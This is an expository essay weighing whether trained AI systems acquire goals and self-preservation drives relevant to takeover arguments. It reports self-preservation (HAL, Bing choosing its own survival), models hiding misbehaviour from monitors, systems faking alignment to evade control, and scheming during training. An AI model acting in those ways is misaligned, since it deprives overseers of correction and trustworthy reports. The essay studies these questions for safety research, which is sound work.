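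The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he says that the fear of robots rests on a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes something to Nietzsche's will to power. Elsewhere he argues that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and gives women as an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes this approvingly in an essay for Human Progress, but adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. The elephants and orangutans also try to stay alive, so all these examples can show that intelligence doesn't require dominance, but not that it can exist without self-preservation.

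Boudry's essay discusses self-preservation using HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. Boudry thinks people find HAL's behaviour natural because they know goals mainly from evolved creatures, whose goals persist from one situation to the next and depend on staying alive. A chess program's goal lasts for one game, or perhaps one move, and no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he says it may be an unfortunate accident that we use the word "goal" for both creatures and programs.

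Boudry identifies the features that would make a goal dangerous, which is more useful than flatly denying that machines have goals, but doesn't show that only natural selection can produce them. A business might well want an assistant that works on a project for months and finds ways around obstacles, and developers could train for that. Boudry recommends that developers give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions. They might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. These are sensible precautions, but the rule works only if the people running the training can detect the resistance.

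### Whether training is a form of selection

LeCun and Zador's argument holds only if AI systems have not gone through anything like natural selection. Natural selection requires individuals that vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer descendants because of those traits. AI development has versions of all three. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to improve its score, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Heylighen similarly describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of evolution's trial and error, because successful responses become more likely and unsuccessful ones die out.

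Three processes are worth separating here, because each favours self-preservation under different conditions.

| Process | What varies | What decides which variants last | When it favours self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The settings of a network's parameters | The score on the training objective | When staying active raises the score |
| Breeding by developers | Models and versions of models | People's judgement of how useful and safe they are | When it makes a model seem more useful, or when testers miss it |
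| Copying without human control | Copies of AI systems | Which copies keep running and copy themselves | Almost always |

Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". In nature, a trait that helps an animal leave more descendants tends to spread, and avoiding death usually helps, so nearly all animals do it. Training instead reinforces whatever raises the score. If resisting shutdown makes no difference to the score, training has no direct tendency to produce it. But if staying active does raise the score, training can teach a system to protect itself without any population of rivals, as when the apple-gathering program learned to pick up shields.

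Machines could also pick up evolved drives from human writing, since language models learn from text written by people who wanted to stay alive. Heylighen argues that the models absorb human values from this text, which he counts as a reason for optimism, but the text also contains our worse values. Boudry accepts that language models can slip into the lying and manipulation they have read about, and he thinks this is reason enough to limit their access to email and bank accounts. He regards this behaviour as role-play with no lasting intention behind it. He may be right, but his account still allows a machine to show self-preserving behaviour without having evolved.

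Most of the recent debate has been about whether AI development resembles natural selection or domestication. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between developers was already exposing AI systems to natural selection, which would favour selfish ones. In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people decide which animals reproduce and choose traits such as friendliness and obedience. Heylighen agrees, and thinks AI development is more likely to produce systems that flatter their users than selfish ones. He worries that this flattery will reinforce people's delusions, which he says has already contributed to psychosis and suicide.

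Müller, Steels and Szathmáry were more worried in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry answered in the same journal that all of today's AI fits the breeder scenario. Müller and colleagues replied in July that breeding can also go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its outward behaviour, and their tests may never reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry accepts that people can judge such systems only by their behaviour, but says this was just as true of dog breeders, who managed for millennia without knowing genetics.

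Dogs didn't have much opportunity to mislead their breeders, though. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop it. This also counts against Boudry's claim that a gene has a stake in deception because its future depends on the result, whereas a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Developers decide which models to release and build on partly by how they behave in tests, so a model that misleads its testers may be more likely to have successors, whether or not anything in it cares about having them.

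### When selection would favour helpful systems

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In their mathematical model, an "aligned" copy spends some of its resources serving humans, while a "self-directed" copy spends everything on replicating itself. Copies in the same lineage share software and hardware, so one failure can hit them all at once. After such a failure, people may choose to restore the copies that helped them.

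A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could favour alignment. Suppose that in a normal generation each self-directed copy leaves three descendants and each aligned copy leaves two. After a shared failure, people restore every aligned copy and no self-directed ones. If a fraction *f* of the lineage is aligned, it multiplies by 3 − *f* in a normal generation and by *f* in a failure. Over four normal generations and one failure, it grows by a factor of

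(3 − *f*)⁴ × *f*

A wholly self-directed lineage (*f* = 0) dies out, while a wholly aligned one (*f* = 1) grows 16-fold. A lineage that is 60% aligned grows the most, about 20-fold, so selection favours a lineage that mostly helps people, even though nothing in it intends to help them.

If self-directed copies learn to restore themselves after a failure, a failure leaves the lineage the same size whatever the value of *f*. The wholly self-directed lineage grows 81-fold, and selection favours lineages with no alignment at all.

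Lo and Zhao derive two general limits for the case where people help only by restoring systems. If people are too bad at telling aligned copies from self-directed ones, selection favours no alignment, even when AI systems can't restore themselves. If AI systems are too good at restoring themselves, selection favours no alignment even when people never make a mistake. When people judge imperfectly, heavy penalties can also make it more advantageous to look aligned or evade control than to be aligned. These results come from theory about a few simplified behaviours, so they don't establish how close real AI systems are to either limit. But they do show that selection by humans need not favour systems that are good for humans.

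Humans may also have less control over which systems run than the comparison with dog breeding implies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that design their own successors, so a single generation can bring a major change, whereas a mutation in DNA usually brings a small one. Humans decide which of the proposed successors to run, but they don't control what the programs propose.

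Both sides agree about what would happen if people entirely lost control of copying. Boudry expects AI systems that survived millions of rounds of selection in the wild to resist being switched off, and he would probably ban self-replicating AI. He reports that Pinker makes the same concession about unsupervised competition between machines. They disagree with Müller and his co-authors about how near this is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that nobody has yet turned the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem into something regulators can measure. There may be no sharp boundary, since imperfect control could favour the systems best at escaping it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports that the April paper raises this danger.

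LeCun and Zador are right that today's AI systems have no survival instinct of the kind animals evolved. But this holds only while people decide which systems get copied, so it can't be the reason to expect people to stay in control.

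## The case that training does not put a goal inside a network

Some machine-learning researchers make the category objection without relying on consciousness or life. They accept that a machine could have goals, but ask how a trained network would acquire one. Engineers write a measure of success into the training code, but a network could score well on it through a large collection of habits, without pursuing any goal. If all the networks people build work this way, premise 2 of the takeover argument is false of them.

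### How a reward changes a network

Suppose a robot comes across empty cans and either bins each one or leaves it. Its whole policy depends on one parameter, θ, which sets the probability p that it bins a can:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At the start θ is 0, so p is 50%. The robot acts, a trainer supplies a reward R, and the training software applies this rule:

new θ = old θ + α × R × (gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)

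The learning rate α controls the size of the steps, and here it can be 1. The gradient measures how quickly the logarithm of the action's probability changes as θ rises. It is 1 − p for binning a can and −p for leaving one.

Suppose the robot bins the first can and the trainer gives it a reward of 1. The gradient is 0.5, so θ rises from 0 to 0.5 and p rises to 62%. If the robot bins the next can for another reward of 1, the gradient is about 0.38, θ rises to about 0.88, and p reaches 71%. If the robot leaves a can and gets a reward of 0, θ stays the same. But if the robot had left the first can and got a reward of 1, the same rule would have moved θ to −0.5 and cut the probability of binning to 38%.

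A modern network has a vast number of parameters, and each update can change all of them, but the principle is the same. In a task with many steps, the simplest version of the method adds up the gradients for all the actions and multiplies the sum by the total reward. The update therefore reinforces every action in a successful attempt, including those that contributed nothing.

R appears in the training rule but not in the formula for p. After those two updates, the robot will bin 71% of cans whether or not anyone rewards it again. This robot has no means of detecting R, although the word "reward" suggests something that it receives and enjoys.

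In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued on these grounds that a trained system does not pursue reward. The update only makes a system more likely to repeat what it did before the reward arrived, although textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. If the robot could also press the button that issues rewards, and would receive a reward of 10 for doing so, that reward would not enter an update until the robot pressed the button. Until then, training would go on strengthening whatever leads the robot to bin cans.

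Turner argued that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that seek reward, just as evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without making them care about doing so. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as a can being in the bin.

The post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* endorses a narrower version of Turner's claim, namely that current reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This follows from the update rule alone. Turner also predicted that trained systems would not come to value reward above other things, which doesn't follow from the rule, because a large network can represent much more than a robot with one parameter.

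The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's thesis fails even for the simple methods he had in mind, because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself learns. For example, engineers might train a network on thousands of rounds of a gambling game in which the best slot machine changes every round and the network observes each payout. To score well, the network has to try several machines and stay with one that pays. Its behaviour then depends on the rewards it observes.

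In 2025, Turner acknowledged overlooking the fact that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore already produce reasoning about how to get reward, and updates can strengthen that reasoning. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He doesn't count a coding model as reward-seeking when it passes a test by writing the expected answers into its program, since it may just have found a solution that its designers didn't want.

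Turner's argument doesn't support the claim that AI systems have no goals. He expected a capable robot trained this way to steer towards a future in which the rubbish is in the bin, so it would have a goal in the functional sense. He denied only that we can tell from the number in the training code what the goal will be. If he is right, engineers can't find out what a system will pursue by reading its reward function, which makes it harder to rule out a wrong goal.

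### Programs that search and networks that might

A conventional chess engine such as Stockfish has a goal in the sense that an engineer can point to the lines of code that search for a high-scoring move. The code that runs a neural network has no such lines. It multiplies the input by the parameters, applies simple functions to the results, and repeats this for each layer to produce an output.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system itself runs a search, guided by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did all the searching. Similarly, training may search through billions of settings to produce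 an image classifier that does no searching of its own.

The bottle cap also lacks a goal in the functional sense, though for a different reason. If someone drills a hole in the bottle, the cap does not respond. A network might respond very well to such changes without containing a search, so the functional definition covers more systems than Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser.

The absence of search in a network's code is also weaker evidence than it looks. The code would be the same whether the network had learned to label photographs or to plan routes, because the difference is in the parameters. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could find parameters that carry out a search. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits below the optimiser that trained it. They note that the best programs for chess, Go and shogi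 at the time relied on a hand-written search guided by learned judgement. They suggest that a network that had to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one. Experiments on the internals of real networks are needed to find out whether any have done so.

### The goal slot

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further than Turner and question whether a network has any underlying goal. They argue against the fear of *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, had argued that scheming was worryingly plausible because almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well during training, whereas a system that behaves well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. He thought we should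 therefore take schemers seriously when we don't know which goals training favours.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs, and nearly every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers for the rest. But trained networks do generalise to sums outside their training data, so counting the possible outcomes of training is a poor guide to which one will occur.

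Carlsmith accepted in a reply that his style of reasoning would have given substantial weight to the wrong answer about arithmetic, but thought this might have been a reasonable guess for someone who knew nothing about how training behaves. The success with arithmetic shows that training avoids one sort of bad solution. To conclude that it also avoids schemers, we would need to know what feature makes training more likely to find a solution, and whether schemers lack that feature.

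Someone might also defend the counting argument by saying that goals are special because they explain the rest of a system's behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this view *goal realism*. In its simplest form, the view is that a system has a slot that holds a goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, and training fills the slot. They propose *goal reductionism* instead, the view that a network learns many rules of thumb, each triggered by particular circumstances, and that saying it has a goal is just a compact way to summarise the resulting behaviour.

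Proponents of this view have a practical reason to doubt that training will produce a separate slot for a goal. A system that could serve any goal placed in the slot would need skills and information that are irrelevant to the goal it actually has. A network that mixes its aims with its skills can specialise and do the same job with fewer skills and less information.

They also think reductionism makes goals easier to predict, because nearly all training teaches a network to imitate some body of data. They say this is true even of the sort of update that the can-binning robot went through, where a reward makes the robot imitate its own successful action and a lower-than-expected reward makes it less likely to repeat the action. So to predict what a system will pursue, we should look at the behaviour in its training data. This works well when people wrote the data, but less well when the system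 generates its own by trial and error. Nobody had shown the boat-racing program how to circle for points, so its designers could have found that behaviour in the data only after the program had started doing it.

Reductionism doesn't remove the worry about wrong goals either. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. A reductionist can say that before the new maze there was no hidden fact about which of the two it "really" wanted. Belrose and Pope say something similar about a frog that snaps at flies, which are also small black dots. But someone who needs the system to reach a blue door still has a problem, because it may skilfully navigate to a red object instead.

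The problem is less serious if training can easily prevent it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a program was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The program learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix this. That is encouraging, but the researchers had to know which two things to separate, and it is easier to separate collecting a coin from going right than helping people from seeming to help them.

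Belrose and Pope take a milder position than some people who use their argument. In a later discussion, Belrose described the section on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative" for readers who still wanted to rescue the counting argument. Belrose also said the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

The passage that Belrose and Pope quote from Carlsmith describes how other people talk, and Carlsmith himself doesn't assume that a network has a slot for its goal. *Scheming AIs* contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where one could separate the goal from the machinery that pursues it, with "messy" goal-directedness, which comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question which kind AI systems will have, and he puts people somewhere in the middle. Someone may not want a cookie until he walks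 past the jar, and a bond trader may do better with good instincts than by reasoning out every trade, but people can also work out how to do an unfamiliar task. People are messy and still seek power, so messiness doesn't make a system safe.

Scheming may be harder, though, if an AI system's values and skills are mixed together. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, one who loves the work and an animal-rights advocate who wants the wages to give to animal charities. The advocate will probably be worse at the job because his compassion interferes with it. Similarly, an AI system that only pretends to care about its task may perform worse, and training would then select against it. Turning an honest system into a schemer would also take more than replacing a separately stored goal.

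On the sceptical position Carlsmith describes, one can say that a network reliably gets high reward on its training tasks without predicting anything about its aims elsewhere. He thinks the takeover argument requires more than this, because the system has to act coherently in situations it never met in training and reason about the means to its ends. He considers AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because it adapts to some changes in ways that win games, but it is brittle in other ways. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he gives the example of buying a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York. He represents that aim and how the ticket serves it, and this representation seems to explain the purchase rather than merely summarise it. An AI system that planned like this would have a goal by a fairly demanding standard.

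Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, and Belrose and Pope put it at perhaps 0.1% or less. The estimates differ partly because Carlsmith assumes a system that is already coherently goal-directed, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a person, while Belrose and Pope estimate the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems generally.

### Language models and the characters they play

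For chatbots, the most developed alternative to an inner goal is the idea of a part in a play. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from what a language model computes, which is the probability of each possible next word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word) given the words so far:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

To make a chatbot, engineers put a description of a helpful assistant at the start of the text and let the model continue the conversation. The most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. But if the conversation begins to resemble a story about a machine under threat, the most likely continuation may be what that machine would say. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The internet has many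 characters who want to live, including fictional AI systems that turn on people.

They conclude that the underlying model has no beliefs or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and no agenda behind the characters. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about the object, and then asks the chatbot to reveal it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have settled on one at the start.

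Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could easily overcome this by writing its choice in notes that the user doesn't see. An aim written in notes could also last for as long as the system kept consulting them. They also warn that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat, if it could send emails or move money. A person it defrauded would still lose money, even if the chatbot was only playing a character.

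Their account covers models that have learned only to predict text. They were unsure how far it would hold after reinforcement learning, and warned that the distinction between the model and its characters might start to break down. That case now matters more, because developers deliberately train a particular character. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic made this an explicit stage of training with Claude 3, and its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

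*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, people who talk to an AI assistant are talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. In its announcement of the persona selection model, Anthropic adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

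The persona selection model keeps Shanahan and colleagues' picture of a character but makes the character much more stable. An improvising actor who takes a new part every evening has no lasting aims in any part. If training keeps one part in place across millions of conversations, and the part includes finishing the tasks that users set, then the whole system will reliably steer towards finishing them. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms, which Shanahan and colleagues had hoped to avoid taking literally. Marks and colleagues' summary of the model leaves open whether there are also sources of agency outside the Assistant. If there are none, the character's aims are the ones that matter, and developers have some influence over them.

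### Why varied and long tasks might favour a search

None of this explains why training would produce a network that searches for good outcomes when habits might do. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model in which the answer depends on how varied the tasks are. They measure search effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs its own strategy. It can spend them on ready-made habits, which it must divide among the N tasks, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a task. The total effort that goes into each task is then

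(P − f(x)) / N + x

The network's own search isn't divided by N, because the network can apply all of it to whichever task it faces. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 100 and f(x) is x². The best x changes as follows.

| Kinds of task (N) | Best x | Effort per task from habits | Effort per task from the network's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

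Nearly all the effort goes into habits when there are two kinds of task, but with twenty it all goes into building a network that can search. This fits everyday experience, in which a few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, while people facing unfamiliar problems do better by planning.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and list several reasons why real training might not follow it. Training improves a network in small steps, and a partly built search procedure may be useless, so training might never complete one. Searching also takes time, so engineers who penalise slow networks will favour habits over search. They also say it is unclear whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent objective, or whether search is enough.

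Belrose and Pope describe a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, scores each one by the estimated chance that it will lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They think that even with many plans to choose from, the system would pick ones that exploit quirks in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating, rather than ones that prevent lawsuits by blackmailing administrators or hacking computers. The example shows that an internal score need not become a goal, but it depends on a scorer that learned only which features of past plans were associated with lawsuits. A scorer that could predict each plan's consequences might well rate a clever way of preventing lawsuits above endless cleaning.

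A system that must get results over a long period has more use for that kind of prediction. Carlsmith considers training in which each attempt lasts a month and the reward depends on what has happened by the end. Training then makes an action on the first day more likely if the month turns out well, and penalises a system that ignores consequences four weeks away. Fixed habits might be enough if every month were alike, but if the months differ, a system will usually do better by keeping track of the result it needs and changing course when something blocks it, which amounts to having a goal in the functional sense.

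Training puts direct pressure on the system's goals only up to the end of the month, because no update can depend on what happens later. It doesn't reward the system for caring about next year or anything more remote. Carlsmith suspects that longer tasks still make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the system will be more used to reasoning about the future, but he admits that this is partly a hazy intuition.

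Developers also have reasons to want goals that last longer than any training task. A company that wants an AI system to raise its profits over a year can't wait for thousands of year-long attempts. It could instead reward the system when people judge that its work this week will raise profits later. Carlsmith points out that such judgements are less precise than seeing the results. An evaluator may think a plan will make the company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also seriously harm other people. Training might therefore not distinguish a system that avoids such harm from one that doesn't care about it.

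## The reply that a goal is what a system steers towards

Defenders of the takeover argument answer all three versions of the objection by defining a goal functionally, as what a system steers towards. A critic who refuses to call this steering "wanting" still has to deal with a machine that finds another route when someone blocks the first. Scientists defined purpose in much the same way in the 1940s, and philosophers objected within a few years.

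### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

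Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study an object by how its output relates to its input, leaving aside its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if people could interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They didn't think all machines were purposeful. A clock's designer had a purpose, and its hands move in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself, because its own mechanism steers it towards a ship.

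The torpedo relies on *negative feedback*, in which signals from the goal correct the system's output. Suppose a heating and cooling system measures a room's temperature x every minute and changes it in proportion to its distance from a target g:

new x = x + k(g − x)

The new error is 1 − k times the old one. If k is 0.5 and the room starts 8 degrees too cold, the error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If k is 2.5, the room becomes 12 degrees too hot, then 18 too cold, then 27 too hot. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that follows a moving light and overshoots further with each correction. They compared the machine to patients with a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, whose hands swing wider and wider as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

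On this account, a purpose can guide behaviour without anything in the future acting on the present. The torpedo responds to the signals reaching it now, and would respond the same way even if the ship later escaped. The same analysis covers animals and machines, and it doesn't mention feelings.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions were too broad. The 1943 essay counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also thought it was hard to identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For instance, if a torpedo strikes a ship and explodes, someone has to explain why its goal was the strike rather than the noise.

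In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor, who they said seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their essay. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they asked the reader to imagine a car chasing a man along a road to run him down. They asked whether it would make any important difference to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver. The man has the same reason to jump aside in either case. He would still want to know which kind of driver it was, because a human might relent if he begged and a mechanical driver might chase a dummy.

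The still object is easy to exclude, because it isn't doing anything. A marble in a bowl is harder, since it settles at the bottom wherever someone releases it. But it doesn't adjust when circumstances change. If someone puts a small wall in the bowl, the marble stops against it. A thermostat does adjust, so it has a goal in this sense. Defenders of the takeover argument can accept this, but then they can't treat having a goal as a sign of danger, and they need to say what a dangerous system has that a thermostat lacks.

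Taylor's other objection is more serious for them. If two goals fit a system's behaviour equally well, someone who predicts what it will do elsewhere may be relying on their own idea of what it is for. As with the maze of red doors, we can address this by changing the conditions until the two goals require different actions.

### Whether the goal is in the eye of the beholder

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming only that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict in this way across a wide range of cases.

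That seems to put goals back in the mind of the observer, where Searle said a computer's motives were. Dennett answered in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item. Suppose someone listed a chess program's replies to a million positions. A person who assumed that the program plays to win couldn't reproduce the whole list, but could predict many of the replies, as well as the results of future games. No such assumption would help with a program that picks its moves at random, and this difference between the two programs exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

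List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, still finds Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter, and treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency instead. Physicists can explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, which is a good reason to believe in it, but gravity doesn't consist in being useful to physicists. Similarly, if people can best explain a system by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one. List defines an intentional agent as something that acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent or rank states to bring about.

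A critic might answer that there is only an algorithm underneath. List's reply is that a true description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false. When he raises his arm in a committee to vote yes, neurons are firing, but his intention to vote yes explains the movement better than a description of the neurons would. He proposes that a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent wouldn't have acted that way without it, and would have done so again with the same state in similar circumstances.

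A delivery robot with a stored destination could pass this test. It would go somewhere else if that destination were different, but small changes to the lighting or traffic wouldn't change where it went. So the stored destination helps cause what the robot does, although nobody has shown that the robot feels anything. This answers the worry that a machine's goals can't cause anything because they exist only in our interpretation, but not the separate worry that some systems have no such state. List discusses the objection that a language model gives inconsistent answers to different users, and so has nothing stable enough to be a belief. He cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who regard the question as largely empirical and argue that a model trained only to predict text might still develop accurate internal representations because they help it to predict.

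List treats consciousness as a separate matter, since a system could in principle choose and control its actions without experiencing anything. He compares AI systems to corporations, which economists describe as agents that maximise profit. An economist who says that a firm wants to drive out its competitors isn't claiming that the firm has feelings, and a firm without feelings can still threaten its competitors.

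But List is more cautious than most defenders of the takeover argument. He declines to call a chess computer or a thermostat a choice-making agent, because people can explain both without talk of choice. A chess computer follows a fixed rule that takes it from each position to one next position. List acknowledges in a note, however, that if stating this rule requires mentioning the program's objective, one might argue that the explanation still uses the language of choice. There are also far too many chess positions for anyone to write the rule out position by position. He accepts that ascribing agency is reasonable when a system is so complex that other explanations are practically impossible, and a strong chess program may be nearly that complex.

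### Kasparov's mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spend little time on such questions. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary", a line that The Hinternet quotes. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, they add that a system can behave as though it wants to win, by overcoming obstacles and persisting until it gets a result, without feeling any drive to do so.

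Their main example is Garry Kasparov. In 1989, when two leading grandmasters had already lost to chess computers, an interviewer asked Kasparov, then world champion, whether a computer would ever hold the title. He called the idea ridiculous and said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, which he took to include intuition and imagination. In 1996, in the first game of a match against IBM's Deep Blue, the computer sacrificed a pawn for no obvious gain. The sacrifice broke up Kasparov's pawns and left his king somewhat exposed. He had thought no computer would play such a move, because he believed computers couldn't see the long-term effects of a change in the pawns. He lost that game but won the match, then lost the rematch a year later.

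Deep Blue used a fairly simple formula to judge positions, but it looked so far ahead, along so many lines of play, that its calculations included the long-term effects of a pawn move. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it did lack the intuition Kasparov thought it lacked, and found the move by another method. A robotic arm contains no blood, but nobody expects it to fail as a human arm would if drained of blood. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about motivation. A rising human player who lost all desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue never had that desire and didn't need it to play well.

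They call Kasparov's error *mechanomorphism*, the assumption that a machine must behave as we expect a mere machine to. The opposite error is *anthropomorphism*, the assumption that a machine which can do what a person does must be like a person inside. They think both errors come from believing that a mind has to work like a human mind if it works at all. Someone who believes this may conclude that a machine is humanlike because it works, or that it can't work because it isn't humanlike.

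Yudkowsky and Soares reject both anthropomorphic and mechanomorphic arguments, even when these support their own conclusion. It would be anthropomorphic to expect AI systems to turn on us out of resentment at working without pay. It would be mechanomorphic to expect a very capable system to destroy humanity by carrying out an instruction without realising that people had meant something else. A system that good at predicting the world would know what they meant, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it wouldn't care.

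If whether a system "wants" something depends only on how we define the word, the same must be true of whether it "cares", so they need to define "wouldn't care" in terms of behaviour. They could reasonably say it means that learning what people want would improve the system's predictions of people without changing the outcome it works towards. They also need a behavioural definition of "ends of its own". The phrase can only mean outcomes that the system steers towards although nobody asked for them, not ends that arise from keeping oneself alive, as it would for Jaeger.

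The Deep Blue example also supports less than the takeover argument needs. IBM's engineers wrote the search and the formula for judging positions, so Deep Blue shows that a machine can win without a desire to win, but not that training will give a network anything to steer towards. Kasparov's account of the 1996 match suggests a second limit, which is that "it wants to win" predicted some of Deep Blue's moves much better than others. After losing the first game, he tried to avoid giving the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards, because its play drifted when it had no way to win material or attack the king. He found it useful to treat Deep Blue as having goals, since he worked out its priorities and adjusted his play to them. But he won partly by steering the game into positions where those goals gave it little guidance.

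The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu rejects the remark about the dictionary in his essay for The Hinternet. He counts Yudkowsky and Soares among the AI "enthusiasts", in an old sense of people who work themselves into a frenzy over spirits. He accuses such people of something close to a motte-and-bailey retreat, in which they claim that AI systems are likely to develop malign intentions and, when challenged, fall back on the more modest claim that it doesn't matter whether they do. He grants that Yudkowsky has never promoted the idea that machines are about to wake up. But he holds that much of the book's argument makes sense only if they will, and that whether an AI system is conscious or wants anything matters for predicting what it will do.

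The charge of retreat doesn't fit the older versions of the argument very well. Omohundro's chess robot of 2007, for example, needed no malice to resist being unplugged. The claim about prediction is more important, and it would be true if flexible planning required consciousness, because then no unconscious machine could plan well enough to take over. Kasparov similarly believed that a machine would need imagination to play chess well. He was wrong, but a belief of this kind might still be right about some other ability.

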